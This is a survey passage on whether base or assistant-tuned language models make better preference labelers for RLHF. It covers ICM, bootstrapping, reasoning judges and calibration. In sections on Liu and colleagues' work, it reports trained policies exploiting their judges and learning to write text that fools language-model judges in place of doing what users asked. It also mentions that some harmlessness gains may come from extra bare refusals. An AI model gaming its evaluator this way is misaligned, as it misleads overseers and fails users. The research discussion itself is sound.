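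Wen and colleagues also report that ICM beats Llama's own chat models by a large margin. The models in that comparison share a lineage, but the researchers prompted the chat models zero-shot, while they fine-tuned the base models or gave them as many as 160 examples. A fair test would run ICM on Llama 3.1 70B and on its instruction-tuned version, then train the same reward model on each set of labels. Mahbub and colleagues had base and instruction-tuned versions of six models, but used only the base versions to produce labels.

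### Cheaper ways to elicit the same labels

Shrivastava and colleagues studied which parts of ICM matter, using the same four datasets and Llama base models. Their simplest method puts a few randomly labeled examples in the prompt. It closed between 53% and 93% of the gap between the model's zero-shot accuracy and its accuracy with many correctly labeled examples. On Alpaca, accuracy with a single randomly labeled example was within one percentage point of accuracy with correct labels.

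The Alpaca result supports the main claim behind base-model labelers. A random label carries no information about which response is better, so the model can only have learned from the example what kind of task it was doing, and must already have had the knowledge needed to judge the responses. Part of the base models' poor zero-shot performance may also have come from formatting. Wen and colleagues' prompts ended in a space, after which Llama tends to predict a number instead of a word. Removing the space helped a little with zero-shot prompts, and more with prompts that included randomly labeled examples.

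Random labels were not enough for mathematics, where they left accuracy at about 61% while correct labels raised it to 68%. Bootstrapping closed most of that gap. The model first labels some items without examples, then uses eight of those guesses as examples for labeling another batch, and the new guesses serve as examples in turn. Combining bootstrapping with a ban on contradictions closed 83% to 100% of the gap between zero-shot prompting and prompting with many correct examples. With fine-tuning, the same combination closed 91% to 99% of the corresponding gap.

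These methods also need much less computation. Each time ICM considers a label, it runs the model once for every item labeled so far, so the total work grows with the square of the dataset's size. ICM took Shrivastava and colleagues hours to label 256 items on four high-end processors, whereas bootstrapping labeled 1,000 in about 40 minutes. ICM would need at least 16.7 billion runs to label the 182,831 comparisons in *Constitutional AI*, assuming one run for every pair of items.

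Shrivastava and colleagues could not reproduce ICM's results with the published code. On Alpaca, label accuracy rose to about 75%, then fell to about 46% before the search had covered 256 items. A user with no correct labels would not know when to stop. In a forum discussion of *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, a researcher separately replicating the method also found that consistency and the word naming the concept in the prompt, such as "helpfulness", mattered much more than mutual predictability. Simple bootstrapping is therefore the better starting point for getting labels from a base model.

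The low-cost elicitation methods all fall behind training on correct labels as the training set grows. When Shrivastava and colleagues raised the number of training items from about 2,000 to about 30,000, fine-tuning on correct labels gained around ten percentage points. Fine-tuning on the model's own labels mostly gained nothing, and accuracy sometimes collapsed to near chance. They infer that long training runs on correct labels teach a model something new instead of eliciting what it already knows. Anthropic's 2022 assistants learned from six times as many comparisons, so a developer at that scale may lose a lot of accuracy by relying on elicitation alone.

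### Training a Claude assistant without human labels

In the most ambitious test of ICM, Wen and colleagues built a complete assistant. They had the base model of Claude 4 Sonnet label which response in each of 5,000 pairs was "more helpful, harmless, and honest". Thousands of long production texts won't fit in one prompt, so they fine-tuned the model on labeled examples instead of putting the examples in the prompt. They split the data into parts, trained a copy of the model on all but one part, and used that copy to relabel the part left out. Where two labels clashed, they kept the one the model was more confident in and changed the other to agree. They then repeated the process.

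They trained one reward model on these labels and another on production-grade human labels, then used each to train an assistant for 250,000 episodes of reinforcement learning. The two assistants scored about the same on average. The one without human labels learned faster and did better on chat and safety, but worse on mathematics and code.

This result compares a base model with people, so it is only indirect evidence for choosing between base and tuned labelers. It also depends on the judge, which was Anthropic's reward model for Claude 4 Opus. The judge may have favoured the human-supervised assistant if Anthropic trained it on similar human preferences, or the other assistant if it shares biases with the Claude base model through a common lineage. In either case, a high score from a reward model is weaker evidence than approval from people, especially on safety, where Kutasov and colleagues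 found one of Anthropic's reward models unreliable outside ordinary chat.

An earlier version of the experiment used the smaller Claude 3.5 Haiku and 20,000 episodes, with a different Anthropic reward model as judge. The assistant trained without human labels won 60% of comparisons with its human-supervised counterpart. The released version of Claude 3.5 Haiku, which was trained for much longer on far more data, won 92% of comparisons with the same counterpart.

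Wen and colleagues also tested their reward models on RewardBench, a standard set of response pairs with known answers. ICM did well when human labels were scarce. With Claude 4 Sonnet, a reward model trained on 5,000 of the base model's ICM labels beat one trained on 512 human labels by 6%. Compared with 5,000 human labels, ICM was slightly ahead for Claude 3.5 Haiku but behind on average for Claude 4 Sonnet. Much of the Sonnet gap came from two hard groups of questions, on which most of the reward models scored close to chance while the Sonnet model trained on human labels reached 66%.

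This result counts against the argument that human labels matter less as models improve, because the stronger model gained more from them. Wen and colleagues reply that elicitation can't exceed what a model already knows, and they still expect it to outperform human labels once models are broadly better than people at the task. They may be right about mathematics, but extending the claim to harmlessness assumes that judging harmlessness takes some skill beyond knowing what the developer wants.

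### Poems about the sun

Wen and colleagues designed one task so that ICM would fail. They had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write pairs of poems in which only one poem mentioned the sun, and they counted that poem as the better one. They told the labeler, Llama 70B, only to judge which poem was better, and its labels were no more accurate than random guesses.

The wanted concept has to be salient to the model, meaning a pattern it would readily find in the data on its own. Ordinary writing about poetry doesn't suggest that good poems mention the sun. But this failure concerns unstated preferences. If the prompt had asked for the poem that mentions the sun, a base model with a few examples could surely have found it.

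Some decisions about harmlessness are arbitrary. Anthropic, for example, changed its instructions to raters on whether a bare refusal can be better than an explanation. A coherent set of labels could follow either policy. Without further guidance, a search for coherent labels would settle on whichever policy was more natural to the model, and the developer might not notice.

Wen and colleagues accept that people still have to specify what they want. They propose running ICM separately for each principle in a constitution to label which response follows that principle more accurately, and having people check that the model interprets the principle as intended. The method would then resemble the base-model arm of *Constitutional AI*, but with a search over labels instead of single judgements.

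Labels can also follow a more salient feature instead of the intended one. *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2023) showed that an older method for finding knowledge in a model's internal activations instead found whatever feature was most prominent there. The paper also proved that arbitrary features can satisfy the consistency conditions the method relied on. Mutual predictability is meant to solve this problem, but labels that follow the wrong feature can still predict one another well. *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) found bootstrapping and several other methods unreliable when a more salient feature was present.

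In *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization*, Qiu, Ismail and colleagues (2026) offer a theory of where supervision comes from when nobody supplies labels. They define the coherence of a set of answers as its joint log-probability, the log of the product of the first answer's probability, the second's probability given the first, and so on. A more coherent set takes fewer bits to encode using the model's predictions. They prove that, among methods that penalise answers for being hard to compress, using the predictor closest to the process that generates the true answers gives the best lower bound on worst-case accuracy. They take a pretrained model to be the closest predictor available.

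That last step is plausible for facts, but less so for preferences. If the true answers are the labels a developer wants, a model tuned on that developer's preferences may be closer to them than a base model. The theory explains why elicitation depends on what the model learned in training, but it doesn't show which model learned the right thing. It also applies only approximately to ICM, which conditions each label on all the others instead of on the earlier ones.

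Mahbub and colleagues found that salience varies with how well pretraining text covers a group of people. In one test, a tuned Llama model predicted which of two responses a certain type of user would prefer. It was correct 78.7% of the time with examples labeled by its base version, and 79.2% with correctly labeled examples. Predicting the majority view in different countries was harder, and the method did worst for Nigeria, Indonesia and Britain. The researchers then supplied the correct answer to one question in each of four runs, choosing the question on which the base model was least certain. Accuracy for Nigeria rose by more than 30 percentage points, to 70%.

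Such a large gain from so few answers suggests that the search had found a coherent but wrong set of labels, like the reversed reading of "harmless" in the four-claim example, and that fixing those few answers was enough to move it away from that set. With correct answers to randomly chosen questions instead, Nigeria was still at only 42%. A developer using a base model as a labeler could therefore get a lot out of a small budget for human labels by spending it on questions where the model is unsure.

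### Moral judgement

Alizadeh, Gilardi and Samei (2026), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models*, applied ICM to questions closer to harmlessness. They used four open base models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. The models assessed claims such as "It's polite to quit a job with no notice" on 2,024 items from Norm Bank, a collection of crowdworkers' judgements about everyday conduct. ICM's labels matched the crowdworkers' judgements at least 81% of the time for every model.

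The chat versions did better zero-shot than the base versions, by about eight percentage points for the Llama models. Giving the chat versions many human-labeled examples helped only slightly, and they still did worse than ICM on the base models. This comparison is fairly direct because a model's base and chat versions share the same pretraining, but nobody ran ICM on the chat models. The chat models also judged one claim at a time, while ICM labeled all the claims together, and some Norm Bank items are logically paired with others.

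On ETHICS, a benchmark that covers several moral frameworks, the gains over zero-shot prompting were uneven. Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy rose from 65% to 86% on commonsense morality and from about 58% to 80% on questions of duty and justice. It rose only from 52% to 60% on utilitarian questions, which ask which of two situations is more pleasant. Chat models fine-tuned on human labels still outperformed ICM's raw labels on this benchmark. The weak utilitarian result matters more than one category among several normally would, because a preference labeler often has to compare the consequences of two responses.

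The researchers also tested for social bias with 8,094 statements that combine 38 human rights with 213 groups of people. A model fails when it doesn't affirm a right for a group. Base models failed 11.97% of the time when prompted zero-shot, chat models 9.85%, and ICM 4.1%. But the test's design may favor ICM. Unlike real pairs of responses, the statements form a grid in which each right has the same correct answer for every group, so a method that rewards mutually predictable labels will tend to treat the groups alike, whatever the model has learned about rights.

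Alizadeh and colleagues then used ICM to label 4,000 items, trained a first reward model on them, and used that model to label the rest of the approximately 199,000 training items. The final reward model agreed with held-out human judgements 71.3% to 75.4% of the time, close to the rate for a model trained on human labels. After 10,000 episodes of reinforcement learning, the resulting policy won 71.7% of comparisons with a policy trained on human labels.

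Together, these results are strong evidence against the claim that a model learns moral judgement only from tuning. They give weaker support to the claim that tuning makes judgement worse, since tuning made the models more accurate in the zero-shot comparisons on Norm Bank and ETHICS and reduced failures on the human-rights test.

### Predicting a judge's scores

*Self-Evaluation Is Already There* (Zhang, Shan and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a base model can predict the scores that another model will give its responses. Qwen3-4B-Base, a small base model from Alibaba, answered open-ended questions and then rated its own answers from 0 to 9 on helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. GPT-5.4 rated the same answers. With only a few examples in the prompt, the base model's ratings were closer to GPT-5.4's than random guesses would be.

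Zhang and colleagues call this closeness "calibration", though it doesn't involve stated probabilities. They divide the average gap between the two sets of ratings by 9, subtract the result from 1 and square the difference, so a model that perfectly copied a biased judge would score 1. The base model scored 0.63 on one benchmark, an average gap of about 1.8 points, and between 0.50 and 0.70 on three others.

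Random guessing is also a weak baseline because most of the judge's ratings fell in the middle of the scale. A model that gave every answer a middling rating would beat it. The base model was least accurate for very good and very bad answers, which a labeler most needs to tell apart.

The researchers improved the predictions with Self-Evaluation Elicitation, which alternates short periods of reinforcement learning with supervised training on the judge's actual scores. The reinforcement learning rewards both good answers and accurate self-ratings. The supervised stage trains the model only on the rating tokens, to avoid disturbing its answers. The method raised the score from 0.63 to 0.73 with 160 different prompts, while reinforcement learning alone reached 0.68 with about 5,000. The improvement from only 160 prompts is consistent with the model already having most of the ability. An older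 base model, Llama-3-8B, improved similarly from a lower starting score of 0.50.

The experiment is indirect evidence about which kind of model to use as a labeler. The base model rated its own responses one at a time, whereas a preference labeler compares two responses from another model. Its ratings were also meant to predict the opinion of an assistant-tuned judge. If a base model can learn to do this from 160 prompts, it evidently already contains a good deal of information about how such judges rate responses, including any preferences they acquired from their raters. The prompt and examples used to elicit labels from a base model may therefore bring out the same preferences that its advocates hoped to avoid.

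## The case for assistant-tuned models as labelers

Base models need worked examples, bootstrapping or a search over labels before they judge well. People who favour assistant-tuned labelers think most of that effort is avoidable, because developers have already trained these models to follow instructions such as "Choose the less harmful response". Chat models outperform their base versions zero-shot on moral questions, which fits this view.

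Lambert writes in *Synthetic Data & Distillation*, a chapter of his book on RLHF, that AI companies train the leading models extensively as judges because the companies and their customers constantly use them that way. Most developers can therefore use an existing model as a judge instead of training their own, unless the task depends on information that isn't on the public internet. The strongest proprietary models are also available only in assistant form.

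A tuned model can also read a long policy, reason about how the policy applies to a response, and explain its label in words that a person can check, all of which are awkward to get from a base model. These abilities don't by themselves show that tuned labelers produce better-behaved assistants.

### AI labels against human labels

The main early demonstration comes from Lee and colleagues at Google. They had PaLM 2 Large label pairs of responses for three tasks: summarising Reddit posts, helpful dialogue and harmless dialogue. For each task, they trained one reward model on these labels and another on human labels, then used each reward model to train a policy. The human labels for the two dialogue tasks were ones Anthropic had collected in 2022. The reward models and policies were all versions of the much smaller PaLM 2 Extra-Small. Human evaluators compared the policies' responses with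 those of a baseline that had received only supervised training.

| Measure | Baseline | Human labels | AI labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responses rated harmless | 64% | 76% | 88% |
| Summaries preferred to the baseline's | – | 73% | 71% |
| Helpful replies preferred to the baseline's | – | 64% | 63% |

Training on AI labels worked as well as training on human labels on two tasks and better on harmlessness, where 12% of responses were harmful, compared with 24% for human labels. Adjusting for length, since longer responses can impress evaluators, slightly widened the gap, to 9% against 22%. The labeler wrote out no reasoning for the harmlessness task. Its prompt gave two worked examples and asked which response was more harmful, and the other response was recorded as the preferred one.

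The reward model trained on AI labels produced a more harmless policy than the one trained on human labels, even though it agreed with held-out human labels less often (69.7% versus 72.1%). One possible reason is that the two measures used different judgments. The crowdworkers had compared two responses, whereas the final evaluators marked each response as harmless or harmful by itself. A bare refusal is easily marked harmless when judged by itself, so some of the gain could have come from extra refusals.

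Lee and colleagues' results are good evidence that a tuned labeler can replace human raters. But the study didn't include a base model, so it's unclear whether PaLM 2's base version would have done as well. The results are also weak evidence about labelers trained with RLHF, since the PaLM 2 labelers had only been instruction-tuned.

### Labeler size and direct scoring

Larger labelers agreed with people more often. On summaries, PaLM 2 Large matched the human choice 78.0% of the time, Small 73.8%, and Extra-Small 62.7%. Lee and colleagues also trained a summarization policy on labels from Extra-Small, which was no larger than the policy itself. Evaluators preferred this policy's summaries to the baseline's 68% of the time, compared with 71% for the policy trained on the large labeler's labels. The difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.07), and after adjusting for length both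 figures were 59%.

The 15-point drop in agreement therefore did the policy little measurable harm. This seems at odds with another of their experiments, in which they labeled the same summaries with two different prompts. One prompt agreed with people 78.0% of the time and the other 76.1%, and evaluators preferred the policy from the first prompt 59% of the time. Here too, the reward model behind the better policy was less accurate on held-out human labels. Lee and colleagues warn against generalising from two policies, and conclude that the real test of a reward model is to train a policy with it and ask people to judge the results.

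A reward model learns from responses that the policy wrote before training, so it becomes less reliable as the policy's writing changes. Direct scoring avoids this problem because the labeler rates the new responses, and its ratings serve as the reward. If the labeler assigns a probability of 0.6 to a rating of 7 and 0.4 to a rating of 9, the average is 7.8, and the reward is about 0.51 after rescaling.

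With Extra-Small as the labeler, direct scoring beat the summarisation baseline 74% of the time. Evaluators preferred its summaries to those from the policy trained on Extra-Small's preference labels 60% of the time, or 56% after adjusting for length. For helpful dialogue, the labeler and the starting policy were the same model, and the trained policy still beat the starting policy 66% of the time. Lee and colleagues didn't test direct scoring on harmlessness. Direct scoring with a large labeler also takes a lot of compute, because the labeler has to run on every response during reinforcement learning, whereas a conventional labeler runs only beforehand.

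Scoring responses one at a time can hide differences between them. *Learning When to Act or Refuse* (2026) describes safety training for agents that use software tools. A judge looking at one attempt could only label it appropriate or inappropriate, so two acceptable attempts would get the same label even if only one based its answer on what the tools returned. The researchers therefore had the judge compare attempts in pairs, giving one point for a win and half a point for a tie. With four attempts at a task, the judge makes six comparisons, and each attempt earns between 0 and 3 points.

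### What tuned labelers get wrong

In *HRLAIF*, Li, Xiao and colleagues (2024) used GPT-3.5 Turbo, then a common choice, to label responses to a mix of Chinese and English prompts. They had it reason before scoring and averaged its scores over both orders of the responses. People then checked 500 pairs from each main category. The labeler agreed with them on 78% of open questions, but on only 56% of mathematics problems and 48% of multiple-choice questions, both close to chance. It tended to favour the more detailed and better-presented response, whether or not the answer was right.

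The policy trained on these labels picked up the same priorities. Human evaluators preferred its responses to the starting model's 58% of the time, but the share of responses they considered honest, harmless and helpful fell from 62.9% to 58.3%. The policy had learned to add detail, which introduced more mistakes.

Li and colleagues fixed part of this by giving the labeler the correct answers. The labeler first sorted responses into right and wrong, then compared the reasoning only among the right ones. Label accuracy rose to 82% on multiple-choice questions and 80% on mathematics, and satisfaction with the trained policy rose to 65.0%. The human test had only 240 prompts, so the original fall was 11 prompts and the improvement over the starting model was five. Standard benchmarks give firmer evidence. At the same point in training, the average score had dropped from 47.3 to 39.4 with the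 ordinary labels but had not dropped with the corrected ones.

The labeler had less trouble with harm. Training on the ordinary labels alone reduced toxic responses on a benchmark about minority groups from 1.84% to 0.76%. Li and colleagues then used GPT-4 to find prompts that still drew harmful responses, had the policy rewrite those responses, and trained on about 1,000 pairs of harmful and rewritten text, which lowered the rate to 0.61%. GPT-4 correctly judged whether a response was harmful about 88% of the time. In the human test, satisfactory responses to safety prompts rose from 18 out of 20 to 19 with ordinary labels and 20 with the full method, but the sample is too small to rank the methods.

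These errors aren't clear evidence in favour of base models. A labeler that can't solve a mathematics problem will struggle to mark answers to it, whether or not it has been tuned. The bias toward detail and presentation could come from tuning, but Li and colleagues had no base labeler for comparison.

Tuned labelers also make more mistakes on close calls. *Curriculum-RLAIF* (Lin, Li et al., 2025) had Llama 3.3 70B choose between summaries that people had already compared, and found it less accurate on pairs where the human annotators had been less confident. The paper therefore created most of its training pairs without a labeler. Prompting a model to write one good response and one bad one gave an easy pair with a known winner, and pairing either of these with an ordinary response gave a pair of medium difficulty. Only the hardest quarter of the data, pairs of ordinary responses, needed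 Llama's judgement.

The reward model was trained on the easy pairs first and the hard ones last. The table shows how often GPT-4o rated the trained policy's responses more harmless than the starting model's.

| Policy | Ordinary RLAIF | Easy-to-hard training |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2B | 83% | 92% |
| Llama 3 8B | 88% | 93% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 91% | 96% |

Reversing the order of the same data brought the first two policies down to 82% and 80%, so much of the benefit came from the order. The unreliable labels on hard pairs apparently do less damage once the reward model has learned the obvious distinctions. GPT-4o is itself an assistant-tuned judge, so the scores may overstate how much difference people would notice.

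### Labelers that reason from a written policy

The reasoning labeler in *Constitutional AI* gave such extreme labels that the researchers had to clamp them. Its successors are much stronger, and some developers have built safety tools around them. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) presents two open models that take a written policy and a piece of content, then reason about whether the content breaks the policy before returning a verdict. A conventional safety classifier infers the rules from thousands of labeled examples, so developers have to retrain it when the rules change. With a reasoning labeler, they can edit the policy instead. Anthropic's change of mind about bare refusals, for instance, would have required editing only a sentence or two.

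OpenAI's *Technical Report* (2025) gives results from a test in which each model judged content under several policies at once. OpenAI counted a model as correct only if it matched the reference label for every policy.

| Model | Correct on every policy |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's internal Safety Reasoner | 52.2% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b | 46.3% |
| gpt-5-thinking | 43.2% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 32.5% |

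The scores look low partly because the test is strict. A model that was right 90% of the time on each of six policies would be right on all six only 53% of the time, if its errors were independent. The most useful comparison is between the two gpt-oss models, because OpenAI made the safeguard version by training the ordinary one further. Training for this particular job added 14 points, and the resulting model beat the general-purpose gpt-5-thinking. On ToxicChat, a public benchmark, the safeguard model's advantage over the ordinary one was smaller (79.3% to 76.7%), and gpt-5-thinking beat both with 81.0%.

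These results are only indirect evidence about preference labeling, because the models classify single pieces of content and OpenAI tested no base model. They suggest that a good general assistant is not necessarily a good labeler. The Safety Reasoner learned to classify content through reinforcement learning that rewarded it for matching human experts. *Self-Improving Training & Thinking* (2026) describes similar training for a smaller judge, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, but with rewards for matching synthetic labels.

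OpenAI also reports that gpt-oss-safeguard can be less accurate than a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good examples, and that its written reasoning may include rules that aren't in the policy it was given. A developer who reads the reasoning may spot such a mistake, but shouldn't assume that the reasoning describes the policy correctly.

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, tested whether reasoning labelers produce better policies. They treated the scores of one strong model, gpt-oss-120b, as the truth, and trained smaller Qwen3 models as judges to predict those scores. Some judges gave a score immediately and others reasoned first. They used each judge to train policies, then had gpt-oss-120b score the policies' responses. The task was general instruction following, with harmlessness as one of several criteria.

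Every policy trained with a judge that didn't reason ended up exploiting the judge, whose scores kept rising while those from gpt-oss-120b fell. Larger judges only delayed this. Policies trained with judges that reasoned also scored highly with gpt-oss-120b, and more reasoning helped. The pattern was the same when judges compared responses in pairs, but this took about six times as long.

The judges' agreement with gpt-oss-120b, measured beforehand, would not have predicted the difference. On a scale where 0 is chance and 100 is perfect, the largest judge without reasoning, with 14 billion parameters, reached 87.8. A reasoning judge with 4 billion parameters reached only 85.9, yet policies trained with it scored much higher.

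However, when Liu and colleagues read the responses of a top-scoring policy, they found that it had learned to write text that fools language-model judges, including GPT-4.1 on a public benchmark, instead of doing what the user asked. A policy can therefore score well with both the labeler used to train it and a stronger one that wasn't, while its responses get worse for people. All the judges in the experiment were assistant-tuned, so it is unclear whether a base model would be fooled by the same text.

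### What developers use now

Developers outside Anthropic have moved towards tuned judges while continuing to use human labels. According to Lambert, AI-written responses have largely replaced human ones in instruction tuning, but the leading companies still treat human preference data as a competitive advantage. For several of its Nemotron models, NVIDIA combined human preferences bought from Scale AI with feedback from language models. Researchers have also released models built for judging, such as Prometheus, but few published training recipes use them.

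A newer practice is to judge responses against a rubric, a list of criteria written for one prompt. If the prompt requests five obscure artefacts for a museum exhibit, the rubric might require exactly five artefacts, each from a different culture, and clear, engaging writing. A language model usually writes the rubric, and a second model call applies it. This breaks a vague judgement into smaller ones that are easier to get right. Liu and colleagues found that rubrics from gpt-oss-120b raised an untrained 14-billion-parameter judge's agreement from 41.7 to 60.9. But policies still learned to exploit a trained judge that used rubrics without reasoning.

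OpenAI trains its main reasoning models on the text of its safety policies so that they can reason about the rules, an approach it calls deliberative alignment. It also runs the Safety Reasoner on the output of products such as the video generator Sora 2. In some recent launches, safety reasoning used as much as 16% of total computing power. OpenAI evidently finds the labels useful, since it produces them at this scale, though checking a product's output is a different task from choosing between two responses for training.

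The popularity of tuned judges is weak evidence that they label better than base models would, since convenience and availability could explain much of it.

### Better feedback or just a stronger model

A tuned labeler may pass on whatever its developers trained into it. Lee and colleagues warn that a policy could amplify the labeler's biases, and recommend that trained human experts remain the standard in fields such as medicine and law. Sharma, Keh and colleagues (2024) suggest in *A Critical Evaluation of AI Feedback for Aligning Large Language Models* that when AI feedback improves a policy, the improvement may come simply from exposing a weak model to a stronger one.

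Developers trained many open models at the time in two steps, first fine-tuning them on responses from GPT-3.5, then training them on preferences from GPT-4, a much better model. Sharma and colleagues reproduced this with several base models and found that the second step often raised the win rate on a test of instruction following by more than ten percentage points. But fine-tuning the same base models on GPT-4's responses, with no preference step, worked as well or better. When they used GPT-4 for both steps, its preferences added little or nothing. They found the same when they replaced GPT-4 with Anthropic's Claude.

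The test should have favored preference training, since the model that labeled the preferences also judged the final responses, using the same prompt. Sharma and colleagues' explanation is that labels can only rank the responses someone has sampled. They illustrate this with a toy problem with 100 possible actions. A weak student usually picks actions around the 40th percentile of quality, and a teacher around the 80th. Even after training on 500,000 correctly labeled pairs of its own actions, the student performed well below a model that had copied the teacher.

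The drift penalty helps explain why. With β = 1, even a label of 0.98 raises the odds of the better response only 49-fold. If the policy initially writes that response once for every 10,000 times it writes the worse one, the best possible policy still writes it only about once for every 200. Lowering β would raise the odds further, but would also let the policy exploit more of the reward model's flaws.

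Lee and colleagues' results answer part of this objection. In their helpfulness experiment, the labeler was the same model as the starting policy, so the policy improved without learning from a stronger model. The position paper *It's Time to Optimize LLMs for Self-Consistency* (2026) explains that such self-improvement requires good behaviour to be easier to verify than to generate. Sharma and colleagues doubt that this always holds, because language models are often better at writing answers than at choosing between them. Li and colleagues' labeler, for example, scored 48% on multiple-choice questions.

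AI feedback may work better for harmlessness than for the tasks Sharma and colleagues studied. A helpful assistant often complies with harmful requests but sometimes refuses or objects, so the sampled pairs are likely to contain a good response for the labeler to pick out. Sharma and colleagues expect AI feedback to work when the pairs include good enough responses and the labels are accurate. They limit their claim to how developers were using it.

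Still, nobody has ruled out their explanation for the best harmlessness result. The labeler behind Lee and colleagues' 88% was far larger than the policy, and they didn't fine-tune a policy on that labeler's own responses for comparison. In Liu and colleagues' experiment, the benefit of reasoning depended on help from a stronger model. The successful judges had learned from gpt-oss-120b's written reasoning as well as its scores. When the researchers trained a 4-billion-parameter judge to reason without those examples, its agreement was almost the same, at 85.1, but policies went back to exploiting it.

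This doesn't make a base model the better labeler, because copying a labeler's responses works only if the labeler writes good ones, and a tuned model does that far more readily than a base model. If Sharma and colleagues are right, a developer with access to a strong assistant should first train on the assistant's responses, then add its preference labels only if they improve the results further.

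## Whether tuning damages calibration, and whether that harms the labels

Tuning tends to make language models overconfident, so a developer who trains on a tuned model's preferences has to decide whether to keep its probabilities or only its choices. If the developer uses the probabilities as soft labels, an overconfident labeler pushes the policy too hard, even on pairs it gets wrong. Overconfidence is a separate problem from choosing worse, and developers can often reverse part of it.

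### Measuring calibration

The usual measure is expected calibration error (ECE). One sorts a labeler's predictions into bins by confidence, often ten of them, and compares the average confidence in each bin with the share of predictions that were right. ECE is the average of these gaps, weighted by the number of predictions in each bin:

ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

The Brier score, which Glenn Brier proposed for weather forecasts in 1950, is the mean squared difference between each probability p and the outcome y, which is 1 if the prediction was right and 0 if it was wrong:

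Brier = (1/N) Σ (p − y)²

Lower is better for both. Suppose a careful labeler judges ten pairs. It gives its choice 0.9 on five of them and gets four right, and gives its choice 0.6 on the other five and gets three right. Then

ECE = 0.5 × |0.8 − 0.9| + 0.5 × |0.6 − 0.6| = 0.05

Brier = (4 × 0.01 + 1 × 0.81 + 3 × 0.16 + 2 × 0.36) / 10 = 0.205

Two other labelers make the same ten choices. One is overconfident, with log-odds 2.5 times as large, so 0.9 becomes 0.996 and 0.6 becomes 0.734. The other is flat and gives 0.7 every time.

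| Labeler | Confidence in its choices | ECE | Brier | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 0.9 or 0.6 | 0.05 | 0.205 | 0.62 |
| Overconfident | 0.996 or 0.734 | 0.16 | 0.228 | 0.62 |
| Flat | 0.7 | 0 | 0.210 | 0.50 |

The flat labeler has a perfect ECE even though its probabilities give no information about which labels to rely on. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2026) points out that ECE has this weakness and the Brier score doesn't. The last column is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer got more confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, counting ties as half. It depends only on the order of the confidences, so it is the same for the careful and the overconfident labeler.

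ECE is also noisy in small samples. If a bin holds only five labels, each given with 90% confidence, even a perfectly calibrated labeler will show some error, because it can't be right exactly 4.5 times. Papers also differ in how they form the bins and whether they count every answer option or only the top one, so ECEs from different papers are not directly comparable.

### Why reinforcement learning sharpens probabilities

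Pretraining favours accurate probabilities. If (A) is the next token in 70% of similar contexts, the cross-entropy loss is lowest when the model gives (A) a probability of 0.7, for the same reason that a reward model fits its labels.

Reinforcement learning has a different optimum. Suppose the model earns 1 for a right choice and 0 for a wrong one, and (A) is right 70% of the time. If it picks (A) with probability q, its expected reward is

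0.7q + 0.3(1 − q) = 0.3 + 0.4q

which is highest at q = 1. The penalty for drifting from the starting point holds q back, but not by much. With β = 0.1, the best policy multiplies the odds of (A) by exp(0.4 / 0.1), or about 55, and a model that started at 0.7 ends at 0.992.

RLHF mostly scores conversation, not multiple-choice answers, so its effect on multiple-choice calibration needs an explanation. Xiao, Hou and colleagues (2025), in *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models*, attribute it to "preference collapse". A model trained on preference pairs comes to give the winning response a higher probability than the share of people who preferred it, and they argue that this tendency generalises to choosing among lettered options.

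Reward models can also inflate the confidence that a model states in words. In *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024) appended a random confidence score, either between 0 and 3 or between 7 and 10, to copies of the same response. The reward models they tested consistently scored the high-confidence copy above the low-confidence one, even when the response was bad. A policy trained against such a reward model therefore gets more reward for sounding sure.

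### The early evidence

Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, found that Anthropic's large base models were well calibrated on a wide range of multiple-choice questions, as long as the prompt listed the options by letter. Calibration improved with model size and worked examples. A policy that Anthropic had trained with RLHF to be helpful and harmless was very poorly calibrated, but dividing its log-probabilities by a single fitted number, a temperature of 2.5, largely fixed the problem on three evaluations. Kadavath and colleagues called this "a quick experiment" and warned that heavier reinforcement learning might do damage that temperature scaling could not repair.

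The calculation above suggests why a single temperature can correct much of the overconfidence. When a calibrated model's probability is close to 0.5, the best policy multiplies its log-odds by roughly 1 + 1/(2β), which is 2.5 if β is one third. At that setting, reinforcement learning turns 0.6 into 0.73, 0.9 into 0.990 and 0.98 into 0.999. A temperature of 2.5 then brings them back to 0.60, 0.86 and 0.94, so the correction is nearly exact for close calls but somewhat too strong for confident ones.

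OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4 also showed that calibration got worse after post-training. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense cite it as a notable exception among developers. They checked the public reports for nine more recent model families, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, and found no calibration results.

Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *On the Calibration of Large Language Models and Alignment*, found that instruction tuning generally worsened the calibration of LLaMA-7B, an early base model from Meta, and that more passes over the data usually worsened it further. Alpaca, a set of instructions and responses generated by a GPT model, did more harm than a set written by volunteers, perhaps because Alpaca's examples were more alike. Calibration didn't get significantly worse when the researchers followed instruction tuning with what they call RLHF.

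This seems to conflict with what Kadavath and colleagues found, but the two experiments tested different things. The policy that Kadavath and colleagues studied was trained from a pretrained model without a separate stage of instruction tuning, so most of the damage to its calibration presumably came from reinforcement learning. Zhu and colleagues started reinforcement learning from a model that instruction tuning on Alpaca had already made overconfident. They also used LoRA, which leaves the original weights alone and trains a small number of added ones, and their own instruction-tuning results show that LoRA protects calibration. Their result is therefore weak evidence that reinforcement learning is harmless. Leng and colleagues found that reinforcement learning made stated confidence less accurate in models that had already been instruction-tuned, though it generally made their answers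 more accurate. Instruction tuning and reinforcement learning can probably each damage calibration.

### Base and tuned versions compared

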